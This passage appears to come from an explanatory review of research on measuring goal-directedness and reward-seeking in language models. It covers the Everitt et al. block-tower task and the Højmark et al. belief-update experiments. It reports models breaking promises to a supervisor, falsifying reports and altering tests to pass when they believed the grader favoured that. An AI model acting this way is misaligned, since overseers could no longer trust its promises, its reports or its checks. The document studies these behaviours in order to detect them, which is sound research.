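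Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure bias only on tasks with a well-defined right answer. They also believe their tasks involved no serious mismatch between what training rewards and what developers want. Where there is such a mismatch, they expect it to account for most of the remaining error as models improve.

### Comparing results with abilities

One way to rule out lack of skill is to measure skill separately, which maximum entropy goal-directedness doesn't do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead compare what a model achieves with what its abilities should allow:

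$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result its abilities allow} - \text{random result}}$$

A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, even if they are poor, and a score of 0 means it does no better than acting at random.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks by typing commands in a simulated world. The blocks were 5 to 10 centimetres high. The model could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. To find out how well it could measure, the researchers gave it a separate task of estimating just one block's height. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured that well in the main task.

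With four blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the best two make one of 17. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough that its towers should average 16.8 centimetres, but they average 16.35. It has achieved 1.35 of the 1.8 centimetres it should gain over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025, all of which have since been overtaken by newer ones. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block only once, although it wrote that it should probably take several readings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

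A low score on this measure can't be due simply to an inability to measure blocks, because the model has already shown it can measure them. Models might also do worse because a larger task involves a longer conversation. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length was not the full explanation. According to the records, models also nearly always knew how to approach the task.

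Everitt and colleagues measured only how far models pursued the goal in their instructions, so a low score could mean carelessness or a competing aim. For example, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, in which case stopping after taking one reading would serve that goal. Encouragement such as "really go for it" improved results somewhat, but not to the level that the models' abilities allowed.

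*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to separate ability from purpose by changing the task. A language model's performance in a grid held up when the researchers altered the layout without making the task harder, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals could distract the model. The researchers also looked for information about the goal in the model's internal activity.

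### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Much of a language model's later training is reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn from this to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what people want, both kinds of model behave identically, so an observer can't tell them apart.

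In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) intervened by changing what models believed about the grader. Telling a model what the grader wanted was unreliable, because the model might recognise that it was being tested. One model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. So the researchers trained models further on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and company style guides, that described what the grader and other parties preferred.

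One experiment used two copies of each model. The first copy learned that the grader rewards a certain programming style and that users prefer the alternative, and the second learned the reverse. If the model serves the grader, each copy should use the style it learned that the grader rewards. If the model serves users, each copy should use the style it learned that users prefer. If it follows a fixed habit or picks a style at random, the copies should not differ.

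The two parties must have conflicting preferences. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models tended to assume that the others agreed, so a model that started to use the grader's favourite style might have been trying to please its users.

To check the method, the researchers trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three versions. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for two of the versions, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

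They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a training run that left out safety training, so none of them was the version OpenAI released. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 runs.

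| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, swapping the two preferences changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of nearly 70, compared with about 2 early on. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents, so the main change was the fall to 9% once it believed the grader valued honesty. A test in which models could falsify reports gave a similar result.

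Random failure can't explain these results, because random errors would not follow the grader's preference when it changed. A fixed preference for honesty or for finishing tasks would have produced the same behaviour in both columns. The tests of programming style suggest that the late version had not just become more responsive to anything it read about authorities. Over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, leadership and an invented European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other. Differences in how well the versions absorbed the documents or how long they reasoned did not account for the trend either.

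Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat by altering the tests that checked their programs. On short tasks, the average effect of swapping preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned this kind of cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than this one form of it.

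These experiments show whose preferences a model follows, but not why. It might treat approval as an end in itself, or seek it to avoid being changed by further training. The rise during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the added documents may have altered the models in unnoticed ways.

The promise test also shows how the bias-variance method can miss a goal. Suppose keeping the promise is the right answer and the runs in each column are repeated answers to one question. Variance then makes up 13% of the late version's squared error when it believes the grader rewards finishing the task, and 91% when it believes the grader rewards honesty. An observer who saw only the second case would take the few broken promises for random slips, although in both cases the model was following what it believed the grader rewarded.
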